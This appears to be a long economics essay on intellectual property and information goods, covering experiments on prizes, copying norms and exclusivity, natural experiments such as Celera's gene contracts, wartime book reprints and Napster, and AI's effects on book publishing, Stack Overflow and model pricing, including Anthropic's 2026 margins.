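Someone who makes a useful discovery can profit without selling it, by buying things that will become more valuable once everyone knows about it. The first Roman to learn that volcanic ash makes concrete more durable could have bought up ash before telling anybody. *Promoting Intellectual Discovery* (Meloso, Copic and Bossaerts, 2009) compared this kind of reward with a patent-like prize.

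Participants had to solve knapsack problems. In each one, they had a list of ten to twelve items with different values and weights, and had to find the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. Under the prize rule, the first person to find the answer won $66, and the experimenters immediately announced that someone had found it, without revealing what it was. Under the market rule, everyone started with some cash and five shares in each item, and could trade. At the end, each share in an item that belonged to the answer paid $1, and all other shares paid nothing. The payments added up to $66 per puzzle on average. A participant who worked out that an item belonged to the answer and bought ten shares in it at 60 cents each would make a profit of $4.

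At the end, 27% of participants gave the right answer under the market rule and 17% under the prize rule. Shares in the right items also sold for more than shares in the wrong ones, so people could learn something about the answer from prices.

However, the comparison favoured the market in two ways. Market participants had 14 minutes, to leave time for trading, while prize participants had seven. Prize participants also had no financial reason to continue once they heard that someone had won. When Meloso and colleagues gave both groups the same time and held back the announcement, the difference was no longer significant. The market therefore did about as well as the prize, even though it gave nobody an exclusive right to the answer.

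It would be hard to organise such a market for most inventions. The puzzles listed every possible ingredient in advance, whereas a real inventor's best idea may be to use something nobody else has considered. The market also needs people willing to trade with someone who may know more than they do. Meloso and colleagues suspect that overconfidence kept their participants trading, and people who lost money this way for years might stop. The experiment also didn't measure the underuse that worried Arrow, because the prize winner didn't charge anyone for using the answer.

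### Whether people see copying as theft

Exclusive rights are easier to enforce if people think that copying is wrong. In *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023), a post on the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan reviews the chat from the colour experiment. Participants who had never had protection didn't call copying theft. The only explicit objection came from a creator whose protection the experimenters had removed: "stop re-selling my colors or ill stop making and no1 will have".

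Buchanan and Wilson have since tested this more directly, in an experiment described in Economist Writing Every Day's *Summary of You Wouldn’t Steal a Car* (2026). In a virtual world, participants could take "seeds", which the owner then lost, or copy "discs", which the owner kept. They consistently called taking seeds stealing and often urged each other to stop, but they never told anyone to stop copying discs. One participant reasoned that since discs can't be stolen, everyone should take copies. However, each disc still carried its creator's name, and people might object more if the copier also took the credit. Buchanan suspects that companies have moved to subscriptions partly because they expect customers who own a digital copy to share it.

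In *Personality, creativity and adherence to intellectual property*, Guichardaz, Lefebvre and colleagues gave participants the chance to steal creative works that reflected their makers' personalities to different degrees. How personal a work was affected stealing only among participants who already strongly favoured intellectual property rights. If these reactions are typical, owners of information have to rely mostly on law and technology to exclude people, because few will feel that copying is wrong.

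### Paying more because others can't buy

Price theory treats exclusion as a cost, because it leaves out people who would have valued a copy. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that it can also make a good more attractive to those who get it. In their model, the most a person will pay for it is

b = v + α × E[max(w − v, 0)]

Here v is the value a person places on the good for its own sake, w is the highest value placed on it by anyone who is excluded from having it, and α measures the pleasure of having what somebody else wants more. E is the expected value, used because buyers usually have to guess w. Suppose Ann values a T-shirt at $4, knows that Ben values it at $7 and can't have it, and has an α of 0.5. She will pay $5.50. If Ben values it at only $3, she will pay $4.

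Imas and Madarász first tested this with 118 people at a university, who could spend up to $15 on a T-shirt that wasn't for sale anywhere else. Participants wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random. Anyone whose limit was above the price bought the shirt and paid that price, so nobody had a reason to understate their limit. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from buying. The median limit among the rest was $5, double the $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy.

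They also asked 100 people online the most they would pay for a print of a painting by one of them. The median was $4 if everyone could buy a print and $6 if only 60 people, chosen at random, could. This is a 50% rise, though Imas elsewhere describes it as nearly doubling. When others were shut out, 53% of participants offered more, 22% offered less, and the rest didn't change their offer.

Limited supply can make people think that a product is good, but two further experiments make it unlikely that this alone explains why they pay more. In one, 446 people stated the most they would pay for the print, while the number of others who might lose the chance to buy it varied from one to three. The average limit rose by 68 cents, from about $3.70, among people who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, but didn't rise among those who knew that the others wanted it less.

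The other experiment was a series of T-shirt auctions with 274 people. Barring two people at random from a group of six raised the seller's expected revenue from $3.03 to $4.14, even though fewer people were bidding. Barring the people who wanted the shirt least had much less effect.

More production can't satisfy this kind of demand, because the extra value disappears once everybody has the good. But sellers of information don't necessarily gain by turning customers away. In the art-print experiment, exclusion raised the seller's profit only if each print cost about $2 or more to supply. The less a copy costs to supply, the more profit the seller loses by refusing a customer. Suppose a seller can sell 60 copies at $4 or, after shutting out 40% of customers, 36 copies at $6. Exclusion raises profit from $120 to $144 if copies cost $2 each, but lowers it from $240 to $216 if they cost nothing.

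### Exclusivity in human-made and AI-made art

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested whether exclusivity is worth as much when AI makes the product. According to Imas, people bid for art prints that came with different descriptions of AI's part in making them. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to the value of AI-made art. Imas attributes the difference to people thinking that AI-made work could always be reproduced, however many copies exist now. A general dislike of AI art could lower bids for all AI-made prints, but wouldn't by itself explain why being the only copy adds a smaller percentage.

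The preference for human-made art may depend on how sellers present the art. In research described by Columbia Business School, participants rated a piece labelled as human-made more highly when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nothing mentioned AI. Without labels, people struggle to tell AI-made pictures from human-made ones and tend to prefer the AI-made ones. An artist who wants to charge more for human work therefore needs buyers to believe the label.

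Researchers are now testing other goods and a broader range of participants. Heinrich (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered an experiment that auctions artworks and mugs printed with poems to a general online sample, and varies whether bidders learn that a person or an AI made them.

Results from T-shirts and prints are a weak basis for predicting spending across a whole economy. Participants were spending $10 or $15 that the experimenters had just given them, on something they could easily do without. A person who adds $2 to an offer for a print may not pay 50% more for a nurse. Uniqueness is also a large part of the appeal of art, but it adds no value to a tax return. And because household budgets are limited, people who pay more for one exclusive print have less for other things, possibly including other human-made goods. Higher bids in an auction therefore don't show that total spending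 on human work would rise.

The experiments also measure how much more the remaining buyers would pay, but not what the people who go without lose. In the art-print example with free copies, 24 people who would have paid at least $4 go without, and each of the 36 remaining buyers pays $2 more. The seller and the 24 people who go without are worse off. The buyers may enjoy their prints more, but the higher price offsets much of that gain.

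### Valuing what people get for free

The price of a free good doesn't measure how much its users value it. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers estimated this value by offering American Facebook users a choice between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in exchange for a stated sum, which varied from person to person. A few randomly chosen users had to go through with their choice, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The share of people who refused each sum gives a demand curve, and the sum that half of them accepted is the median value, which was about $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

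They used similar questions, without real payments, for whole categories of services. In 2017 the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without online maps. Since nobody had to give up these services, the figures are less reliable than the one for Facebook. They also depend on how the question defines the good. Someone who loses one search engine can switch to another, so all search engines together are worth far more than any one of them.

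People ask for much more to give up a service than they would pay to keep it. *Valuing Facebook*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports median answers of $1 a month to keep using Facebook and $59 a month to give it up. One reason is that people can ask for any sum but can't pay more than they have, and many households couldn't have paid $17,530 for search engines. Another is that people tend to value things more once they own them. Imas and Madarász found that owning the art print raised its value to participants by 70 cents. Buccafusco and Sprigman, whose experiment Brüggemann and colleagues describe, found a substantial gap between the values that writers and buyers placed on poems. Some people may also answer $1 as a protest against paying for something that has always been free.

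The payment people would accept to give up a service measures how much they would lose if it disappeared, while the amount they would pay for it is a better guide to what a company could charge. Estimates of consumer surplus for free services usually use the payment people would accept, and would be much smaller if they used the amount people would pay.

Asking people how much money they would need to give up a service alone can overstate its benefit to them, even if they answer accurately. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, found that students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it. But on average they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Part of the $59 was compensation for being the only one left out. A study that adds up individual answers would therefore count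 TikTok as a large benefit to people who would prefer that it didn't exist.

### Generative AI and surplus at a zero price

Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI. In a 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, they reported that American users wanted $98 on average to give up these tools for a month. They multiplied this by 12 months and about 82 million users to estimate a consumer surplus of roughly $97 billion for 2024.

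The average can be much higher than the typical user's answer. If nine people want $20 each and a tenth, who relies on AI for work, wants $800, the average is $98. Chatbots also compete with each other, so, as with search engines, a user would lose far more if all of them disappeared than if one did. The $97 billion is therefore an estimate of what the whole technology was worth to its users, and no single company could have charged them that much.

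A surplus this large is compatible with scarcity because it leaves out the cost of providing the service. Suppose a million people use a free chatbot that is worth $98 a month to each of them, and serving each person takes $5 worth of chips and electricity a month. The users get a surplus of $98 million a month, but somebody still has to pay $5 million a month to serve them. If the provider has no spare chips, the next million people can't use the chatbot, however much they would value it.

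Users also can't spend their surplus, and GDP leaves most of it out. A student who values her free chatbot at $98 a month has more money for rent only if the chatbot replaces something she used to buy, such as tutoring.

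## Natural experiments: what happened when access to information changed

Laboratory tests of intellectual property are too short to show whether a protected discovery gets less research over ten years. To find that out, economists look for natural experiments, in which a law, a court ruling or a new technology changes access to some works but not to similar ones. Suppose a new law lets anyone copy half of the books in a library. Citations to those books rise from 100 a year to 180, while citations to the rest rise from 100 to 130. The law accounts for about 50 of the 80 extra citations, since the other 30 would probably have come anyway. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that citations to both groups would have risen equally without the law. If lawmakers picked books that were already becoming popular, the law caused fewer than 50.

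### Human genes under contract

The race to sequence the human genome provided an unusually good comparison. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, started sequencing in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Some genes appeared only in Celera's draft until the public project also sequenced them in 2002 or 2003.

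Celera controlled its gene data by contract. Anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the data would be free by 2003. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared Celera's genes with other genes that first became available in 2001.

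| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes (1,682) | Other genes sequenced in 2001 (2,851) |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Possible or confirmed link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Confirmed link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Diagnostic test available | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Celera's contracts explain only part of this gap. The public project had prioritized genes of known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes had attracted less research even before anyone sequenced them. After accounting for such differences, Williams estimates that the contracts reduced research and testing by 20 to 30% overall. For publications alone, the estimate falls to about 15% after accounting for earlier research.

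A stricter test compares Celera's genes only with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene doesn't predict the year in which it was re-sequenced. When the data ended in 2009, scientists had still linked a smaller share of the later group to a disease or other trait. The results are consistent with a gene losing a year of research for each year it was under contract, and with later research not making up the loss.

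Celera was willing to sell licences, but companies often had trouble agreeing on terms. A company that waited until it had developed a test had already spent its research money, so it had little bargaining power. A company that approached Celera earlier had to reveal its idea to a firm that developed genetic tests itself, a version of Arrow's problem of selling information without giving it away. Academics were exempt from most of the restrictions, but one scientist wasn't sure she could share the data with her graduate students.

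Celera may still have done more good than harm. After it announced its plans, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. If each gene lost one year of research for every year under contract, Celera's genes lost about 2,300 years of research in total. Finishing the whole genome, which has about 28,000 known genes, one month earlier would have gained roughly as much, assuming every gene is equally valuable. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera for releasing its genes might have kept the benefit of its entry without delaying research on those genes.

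### Why gene patents made no comparable difference

By contrast, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so simply comparing the two groups would have made patents look better for research than they are. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in how readily patent examiners approve applications.

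Both results can be right, because patents and Celera's contracts restrict different things. A patent has to describe the invention, so anyone can read about the gene and think about how to use it. The patent's owner may never hear of a small research project, or may not think it worth a lawsuit. Celera's contracts applied as soon as a researcher wanted to see the data, and limited what the researcher could share with colleagues. Williams cites surveys of biomedical researchers which suggest that restricted access to data and materials affects which projects they choose.

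Similarly, a company can publish a program's source code and patent one of its methods, or it can keep the code secret. The company has legal protection either way, but other programmers can learn from the code only if it is published.

### Reprinting German science books

During the Second World War, the US government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers bid for licences to reprint science books. Prices fell by an average of 25%, and sometimes by much more. Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry went from $2,000 to $400 a set. The licences lasted only six months, so a publisher that charged too much risked losing its customers to a competitor.

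*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) tracked citations to these books from 1920 to 1970. After the programme, citations to the average book in new English-language publications rose from 0.26 to 0.57 a year, while citations in other languages rose from 0.30 to 0.39. Authors writing in other languages had less access to the American reprints, so the change in their citations gives a rough idea of how much citations would have risen without the programme.

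American science was also growing quickly after the war, which would have raised English-language citations to almost any book. Biasi and Moser therefore added a comparison with Swiss-owned books, which American publishers couldn't reprint because Switzerland was neutral. Using both comparisons, they estimate that the programme raised English-language citations by 67%. According to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021), this came to one extra citation per book every five years.

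Lower prices seem to have worked by getting the books into more libraries. By 1956, both rich and poor libraries held the reprinted books, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Patents that drew on the reprinted books also increased by 15%.

The benefit was much larger in mathematics than in chemistry, although prices fell by similar amounts. Biasi and Moser point out that mathematicians need little more than pen and paper to use what they read, whereas chemists also need a laboratory.

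The main weakness is that publishers chose which books to reprint. They probably picked those they expected to sell, so reprinting a random selection might have had less effect. The effect was also slow to appear, with no clear difference in citations until 1947. In an experiment that Biasi and Moser cite, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles in 11 physiology journals free to read. Scientists downloaded those articles more often but didn't cite them more within the first year, possibly because the effect on citations was similarly slow.

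### Patents struck down in court

Researchers can't learn much by simply comparing patents that survive a lawsuit with patents that don't, because owners fight hardest for the valuable ones. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the random assignment of judges at the US appeals court for patent cases. A computer picks three judges for each case, and the majority decides. The share of patents that a judge votes to strike down ranges from 24% to 76%.

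These differences can decide a case. If three judges each vote independently against 30% of patents, the panel will strike down about 22% of them. If each votes against 60%, the panel will strike down about 65%. Since an owner can't choose the judges, Galasso and Schankerman could compare similar patents that faced strict and lenient panels.

"Patents and Cumulative Innovation" (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) examines 1,357 patent decisions made by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit between 1983 and 2008. Invalidating a patent led to about 50% more citations to it in other owners' patents over the next five years. Inventors have to cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has invalidated them, so the increase wasn't due to a change in the citation rules. It also took two years to begin, which suggests that it came from new research rather than publicity from the case.

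Galasso and Schankerman found the increase in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but found no effect for drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. The increase came entirely from patents owned by large firms, and small firms did most of the new work. This suggests that small firms had trouble agreeing on licences with large ones.

Negotiations over a patent license can fail even when both sides are sensible. A small firm may know that its improvement will earn $2 million after costs, while the patent's owner thinks $2 million and $10 million are equally likely. The owner is sure the firm would accept a fee of $2 million, but expects a fee of $10 million to bring in $5 million on average. The owner therefore asks for $10 million, and the firm drops the project.

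Patents can also help later inventors. If two firms could make the same improvement but only one could profit from it, each may hold back for fear that the other will finish first. A patent owner can solve this by giving one of them an exclusive licence. Whether patents help or hinder later work depends on which of these problems is more common, which may explain why the results vary by industry.

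Of about 1.8 million US patents granted between 1980 and 1999, only 877 reached this court in a dispute over their validity, and those were unusually valuable. Their owners had also expected to keep the patents when they made the inventions. If inventors knew they could never get a patent, there might be fewer inventions to build on.

### Music after file sharing

The genes, German books and patents already existed when access to them changed, so they can't show how many new works people would create without protection. Biasi and Moser cite a study of that question by Giorcelli and Moser, on the introduction of copyright in Italy. Basic copyright led to more and better operas, but extending its length did not.

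File sharing was a test in the opposite direction, because it weakened protection that musicians already had. From 1999, the program Napster let people swap music files without paying, and revenue from recorded music fell sharply. *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study in which the economist Joel Waldfogel found that the quality of new music had not fallen.

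Waldfogel measured the quality of each year's music in three ways: how many of its recordings appeared on critics' later lists of the best music, how much airplay it still got as it aged, and how many copies it still sold. If 2003 had been a bad year, critics would have listed fewer of its albums and radio stations would have dropped its songs sooner.

Musicians were losing revenue, but recording and distributing music was also getting much cheaper. To see how the two changes combine, let V be what an album would earn if nobody copied it illegally, s the share of that income left after file sharing, and C the cost of making and releasing the album. A record company that wants to cover its costs makes the album if

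sV ≥ C

Before file sharing, s is 1. If C is $80,000, the company makes every album that would earn at least $80,000. File sharing then halves revenue. If costs stay the same, the company makes only albums that would have earned at least $160,000 before file sharing. But if costs fall to $30,000, it makes every album that would have earned at least $60,000, so more albums appear than before, even though each earns half as much.

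Waldfogel's result therefore doesn't show that file sharing had no effect on new music. In the example, if costs had fallen without file sharing, albums worth only $30,000 would also have been made. File sharing affected every kind of music at about the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group from which to estimate how much music would have been made without it.

AI could have a similar double effect. It lowers the first-copy cost of text, images and software, but it may also reduce what each work earns, for example if people ask a chatbot for a summary instead of buying the book. If costs fall by 90% and revenue halves, a work can break even with a fifth of the earning potential it once needed. Drugs would still need clinical trials, so their costs might fall much less. If the total cost of a new drug falls by only 20% and revenue halves, the drug needs 60% more earning potential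 than before to break even, so companies would develop fewer drugs.

### Books since language models

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to the NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found using AI-detection software that over half of all releases in 2025 contained AI-written text.

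Average quality, measured by how much use books get, fell over the same period, and the growing share of AI books accounts for the decline. But readers can ignore books they don't want, so a lower average doesn't necessarily make them worse off. If ten out of 100 new books used to be worth reading and now 15 out of 300 are, the share has halved but readers have five more good books to choose from. Justified Posteriors' *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode by two economists, compares releasing more books to taking more shots on goal. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the additional releases were mainly books of modest quality.

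They estimate that AI books raised readers' consumer surplus by 7% in 2025. The gain is small relative to the increase in the number of books because most readers would have found something to read anyway. For example, if 100 readers each get $5 of surplus from a book, and ten of them find a new one that they value $3.50 more at the same price, total surplus rises from $500 to $535, or 7%.

The estimate comes from a model of how readers choose among books, in which similar books are close substitutes. Such models usually assume that readers can compare all the available books without effort. If easier writing means that readers have to sort through thousands of poor books to find a good one, they gain less than the estimate suggests.

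Most of the quality gap between AI books and other books comes from differences between their authors. Authors who use AI tend to be those whose books would have had fewer readers anyway, so the gap doesn't mean that AI makes a given author's books much worse.

Nearly all authors gained access to language models at the same time, so this study also has no unaffected comparison group. Detection software makes mistakes and may miss text that an author has heavily edited. The 7% figure also doesn't measure changes in authors' incomes. If readers spend the same total on twice as many books, the average book earns half as much.

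### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

AI may also reduce the supply of the human-made information it learns from. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions for free, and anyone can read the answers. One good answer can help thousands of people with the same problem, as well as the companies that train AI models on such text. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, other people usually don't see the answer.

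*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared activity on Stack Overflow with that on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. It also used mathematics forums as a comparison, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics than at programming. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these sites. The version published in 2024 puts the fall at 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The fall was larger for the programming languages on which models had more training data, as one would expect if people were turning to chatbots.

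A simple count gives a similar figure. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187. But it compares only the periods before and after ChatGPT, so an earlier decline may account for some of the fall.

The foreign sites are also an imperfect comparison. Some Russian and Chinese programmers found ways to use ChatGPT, which would make its measured effect too small. Stack Overflow also banned AI-written answers on 5 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. If moderators deleted such answers or the ban discouraged some users, part of the fall came from the site's own rules.

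Other research suggests that the damage is limited. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study by Burtch and colleagues, who also found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. People may go to Reddit partly for opinions and company, which makes a chatbot a poorer substitute. It also describes a study by Quinn and Gutt, who found that activity on a knowledge-sharing site fell but the remaining questions became more complex. If chatbots mainly take over routine questions that somebody has already answered, the public loses little new knowledge.

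Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of posts on Stack Overflow, and experienced users cut back on posting about as much as new ones. This suggests that the site lost useful contributions as well as repeated questions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) describes the site's decline as uneven, so a single average may hide large losses in some areas.

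Post counts may also overstate how much people still contribute. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) studies the spread of words typical of language models across the network that includes Stack Overflow. If people are pasting in chatbot answers, the number of posts can hold steady while they contribute less new knowledge of their own.

None of these studies shows that AI models are running out of useful information. Models have become much better at programming since 2022, even though people post less on Stack Overflow. Developers can have a model write a program, run it, and use the program as training data if it works. Human reports are harder to replace this way when a computer can't test the answer, as with a rare side effect of a drug.

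Some of the knowledge that people used to publish may now be in private chat logs, where it is still non-rival but has become excludable. For example, if a programmer tells a chatbot that its fix for a new bug failed and then describes what worked, the chatbot's owner can learn from the conversation but rival companies can't.

### Weighing use against creation

The evidence that exclusion reduces use is stronger than the evidence on how much it encourages creation. Studies with reasonable comparison groups found that Celera's contracts, German copyrights and some patents held back later work. The studies of music and books since language models appeared show that creation can stay steady or grow when first copies become cheaper to make, but they can't separate the effects of lower costs and lower revenue.

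A rough calculation shows how many works protection would have to encourage to make up for the use it prevents. Suppose protection reduces the later use of each work by 25%, the middle of Williams's range, so that 100 protected works get 75 uses each, or 7,500 in total. Without protection, 75 works with 100 uses each would reach the same total. Ending protection would therefore increase total use unless it prevented a quarter or more of the works from being created. Waldfogel's findings make a loss that large seem unlikely for recorded music, but it is quite possible for drugs that cost a great deal to test.

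Economists also can't add up results like these to find the effect on the whole economy, because people may move from one project to another. Imagine 100 scientists split evenly between two groups of genes. If restrictions on one group lead ten scientists to switch, 40 work on the restricted genes and 60 on the open ones. Comparing the groups would show a third less research on the restricted genes, although the total hasn't changed. Society still loses something if the scientists left better projects for worse ones, but much less than the comparison suggests. Williams raises the possibility of such switching for Celera's genes.

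A change in one industry also has little effect on wages and rents elsewhere. When file sharing cut the income from recordings, a sound engineer could look for work in film or advertising, where pay had changed little. If AI makes many kinds of knowledge work cheap at once, pay in those other jobs may fall too.

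## The AI market: prices, costs and profits in 2025 and 2026

How far pay falls in knowledge work depends partly on what AI companies charge. Their market also tests the theory, because a model is a file that anyone could copy, but running it takes chips and electricity every time. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen a great deal since 2023, but businesses have spent more on AI, and much of that money goes to hardware owners.

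### A thousandfold fall in price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of prices. This working paper uses data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. A 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only the OpenRouter data. OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, and programming has recently accounted for nearly half of its tokens. Its customers are mostly young companies that build apps, so the results may not hold for banks or hospitals.

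To compare prices for models of similar quality, the working paper scores models on an index of eight tests and tracks the lowest price at which a buyer could get a given score. For a model as good as GPT-4, that price fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. By comparison, deregulation cut the price of a long-distance phone call by about 90% over 15 years, and computing became about a hundred times cheaper per decade, according to passages of the journal version quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

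Much of the fall in prices comes from better ideas. Improved training lets a smaller model reach the same score, so each request needs less computation, and better software and chips make a given model cheaper to run. Competition then forces sellers to pass on some of the saving.

The average price buyers paid per token hardly changed, however. Throughout 2025 they paid about $1 per million tokens of text they sent to a model and between $2 and $4 per million they got back. They used the savings to buy better models, and the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

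Token prices have therefore collapsed when measured for models of fixed ability, but have barely changed when measured by what customers actually pay per token. Neither measure gives the price of a finished job, because many newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. If the price per token halves but a job takes four times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much.

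### What the elasticity measures

When tokens get cheaper, customers may use so many more that total spending rises. This strong form of rebound is often called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal. It happens when the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, is greater than 1. If the elasticity is less than 1, total spending falls.

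Demirer and colleagues estimate elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, but these are for individual sellers. Any company with enough chips can download an open model, meaning one whose weights are public, and charge people to use it. Demirer and colleagues compare companies that run the same open model and measure how each company's daily sales change with its price. Since the weights are identical, differences in model quality can't distort the comparison.

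Suppose ten companies each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model, and one of them cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 million. That seller's price elasticity of demand is about 1.1. But if 8 million of its extra 11 million tokens are sales that its rivals lost, total use has risen by only 3 million tokens a day, or 0.3%.

Total demand should respond less to a price cut than demand for a single seller does, since customers can switch sellers much more easily than they can find new uses for AI. Even the figure for individual sellers is barely above 1, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that total spending is unlikely to rebound in the short run. They leave open what happens over several years. A company that wouldn't redesign its customer service because tokens are 10% cheaper this week might do so after prices have fallen by 90%.

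Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal over a price fall this large. If the elasticity ε is constant and the price falls to a thousandth of its old level, spending changes by a factor of

1000^(ε − 1)

The margin of error around the 1.11 estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Spending would fall by 87% at 0.7, double at 1.1, and rise 32-fold at 1.5, so even a market-wide estimate with this margin of error couldn't show whether spending would rise or fall. OpenRouter also chooses the seller automatically for some customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from its software and not from customers' decisions.

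Total spending on AI has grown. A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. This growth is consistent with a rebound, but it could also have happened without one, because models improved and more firms learned to use them.

A simple comparison of price and use can be misleading, as the accounts of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, show. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. At the old prices, the third quarter's sales would have brought in about $17.6 billion, so use rose by around 52% while prices fell by around 3%.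 If the price cuts had caused all of that growth in use, the price elasticity of demand would be about 15, which is not believable, so most of the growth must have had other causes.

### Why buyers still pay for closed models

Competition among sellers of open models works much as textbooks predict. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and at least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely available open models. For the same test score, open models cost about 90% less than closed ones, whose owners don't release the weights. Open-model prices also change more often. Weighted by use, about one in ten changed in a given week, compared with one in a hundred for closed models. Most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale.

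Most customers buy closed models anyway. The working paper's introduction says that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, but its weekly figures show the share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling to 25% in December. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) also studied OpenRouter and found that closed models had 80% of tokens on average, at six times the price of open ones, which gave them over 95% of the revenue.

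The gap in quality was too small to easily explain why so many customers chose closed models. The best open models matched the best closed ones on tests within three to six months, and many customers paid for a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher. Nagle and Yue calculate that moving these customers to the better open model would have cut average prices by over 70%. They estimate the market-wide saving at $24.8 billion in 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of that market, so the market-wide estimate is a large extrapolation from a small and unusual group of buyers.

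Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may find it hard to switch, trust familiar brands more or avoid foreign models, but they can't tell these reasons apart. A customer who stays only to avoid the trouble of switching pays the seller a rent, while one who stays because the model is more reliable gets something for the money. OpenRouter makes it easy to connect to a new model, so that step is unlikely to be the main reason its customers stay, though developers may still have to rewrite and retest their prompts.

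Customers seem to see real differences between models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose, while rival models lost very little. In the Microsoft data, most firms that used several models still gave over 90% of their work to one of them. This resembles the market with many slightly different programs, in which each seller has customers who prefer its version.

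Paying six times as much per token can also make sense if mistakes are expensive. Suppose a programming task costs 60 cents with a closed model and 10 cents with an open one, and a programmer paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to fix each failure. Each failure then costs $10, so the closed model is worth the extra 50 cents if it fails at least 5 percentage points less often. General test scores might not show such a difference on a particular company's tasks. The cheaper model would probably be the better buy for translating product reviews, where an occasional mistake does little harm. Some of the $24.8 billion is therefore probably payment for reliability, but nobody has measured how much.

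### What an 85% margin leaves out

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October and November 2026, before selling shares to the public. The Information, a technology news site, ran a newsletter by Palazzolo entitled *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The same margin follows from figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers:

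(16.28 − 2.4) ÷ 16.28 = 85%

This margin is what remains after the cost of answering customers' requests, but before the cost of training models, research and most salaries. Anthropic spent a total of $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the $2.4 billion was all compute, then for every $100 of revenue the company spent $15 on serving customers, $40 on other compute and $49 on everything else, leaving an operating loss of $4.

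(Kahn also says that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development, which is more than its total for all compute. That figure may include researchers' pay.)

| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | All compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
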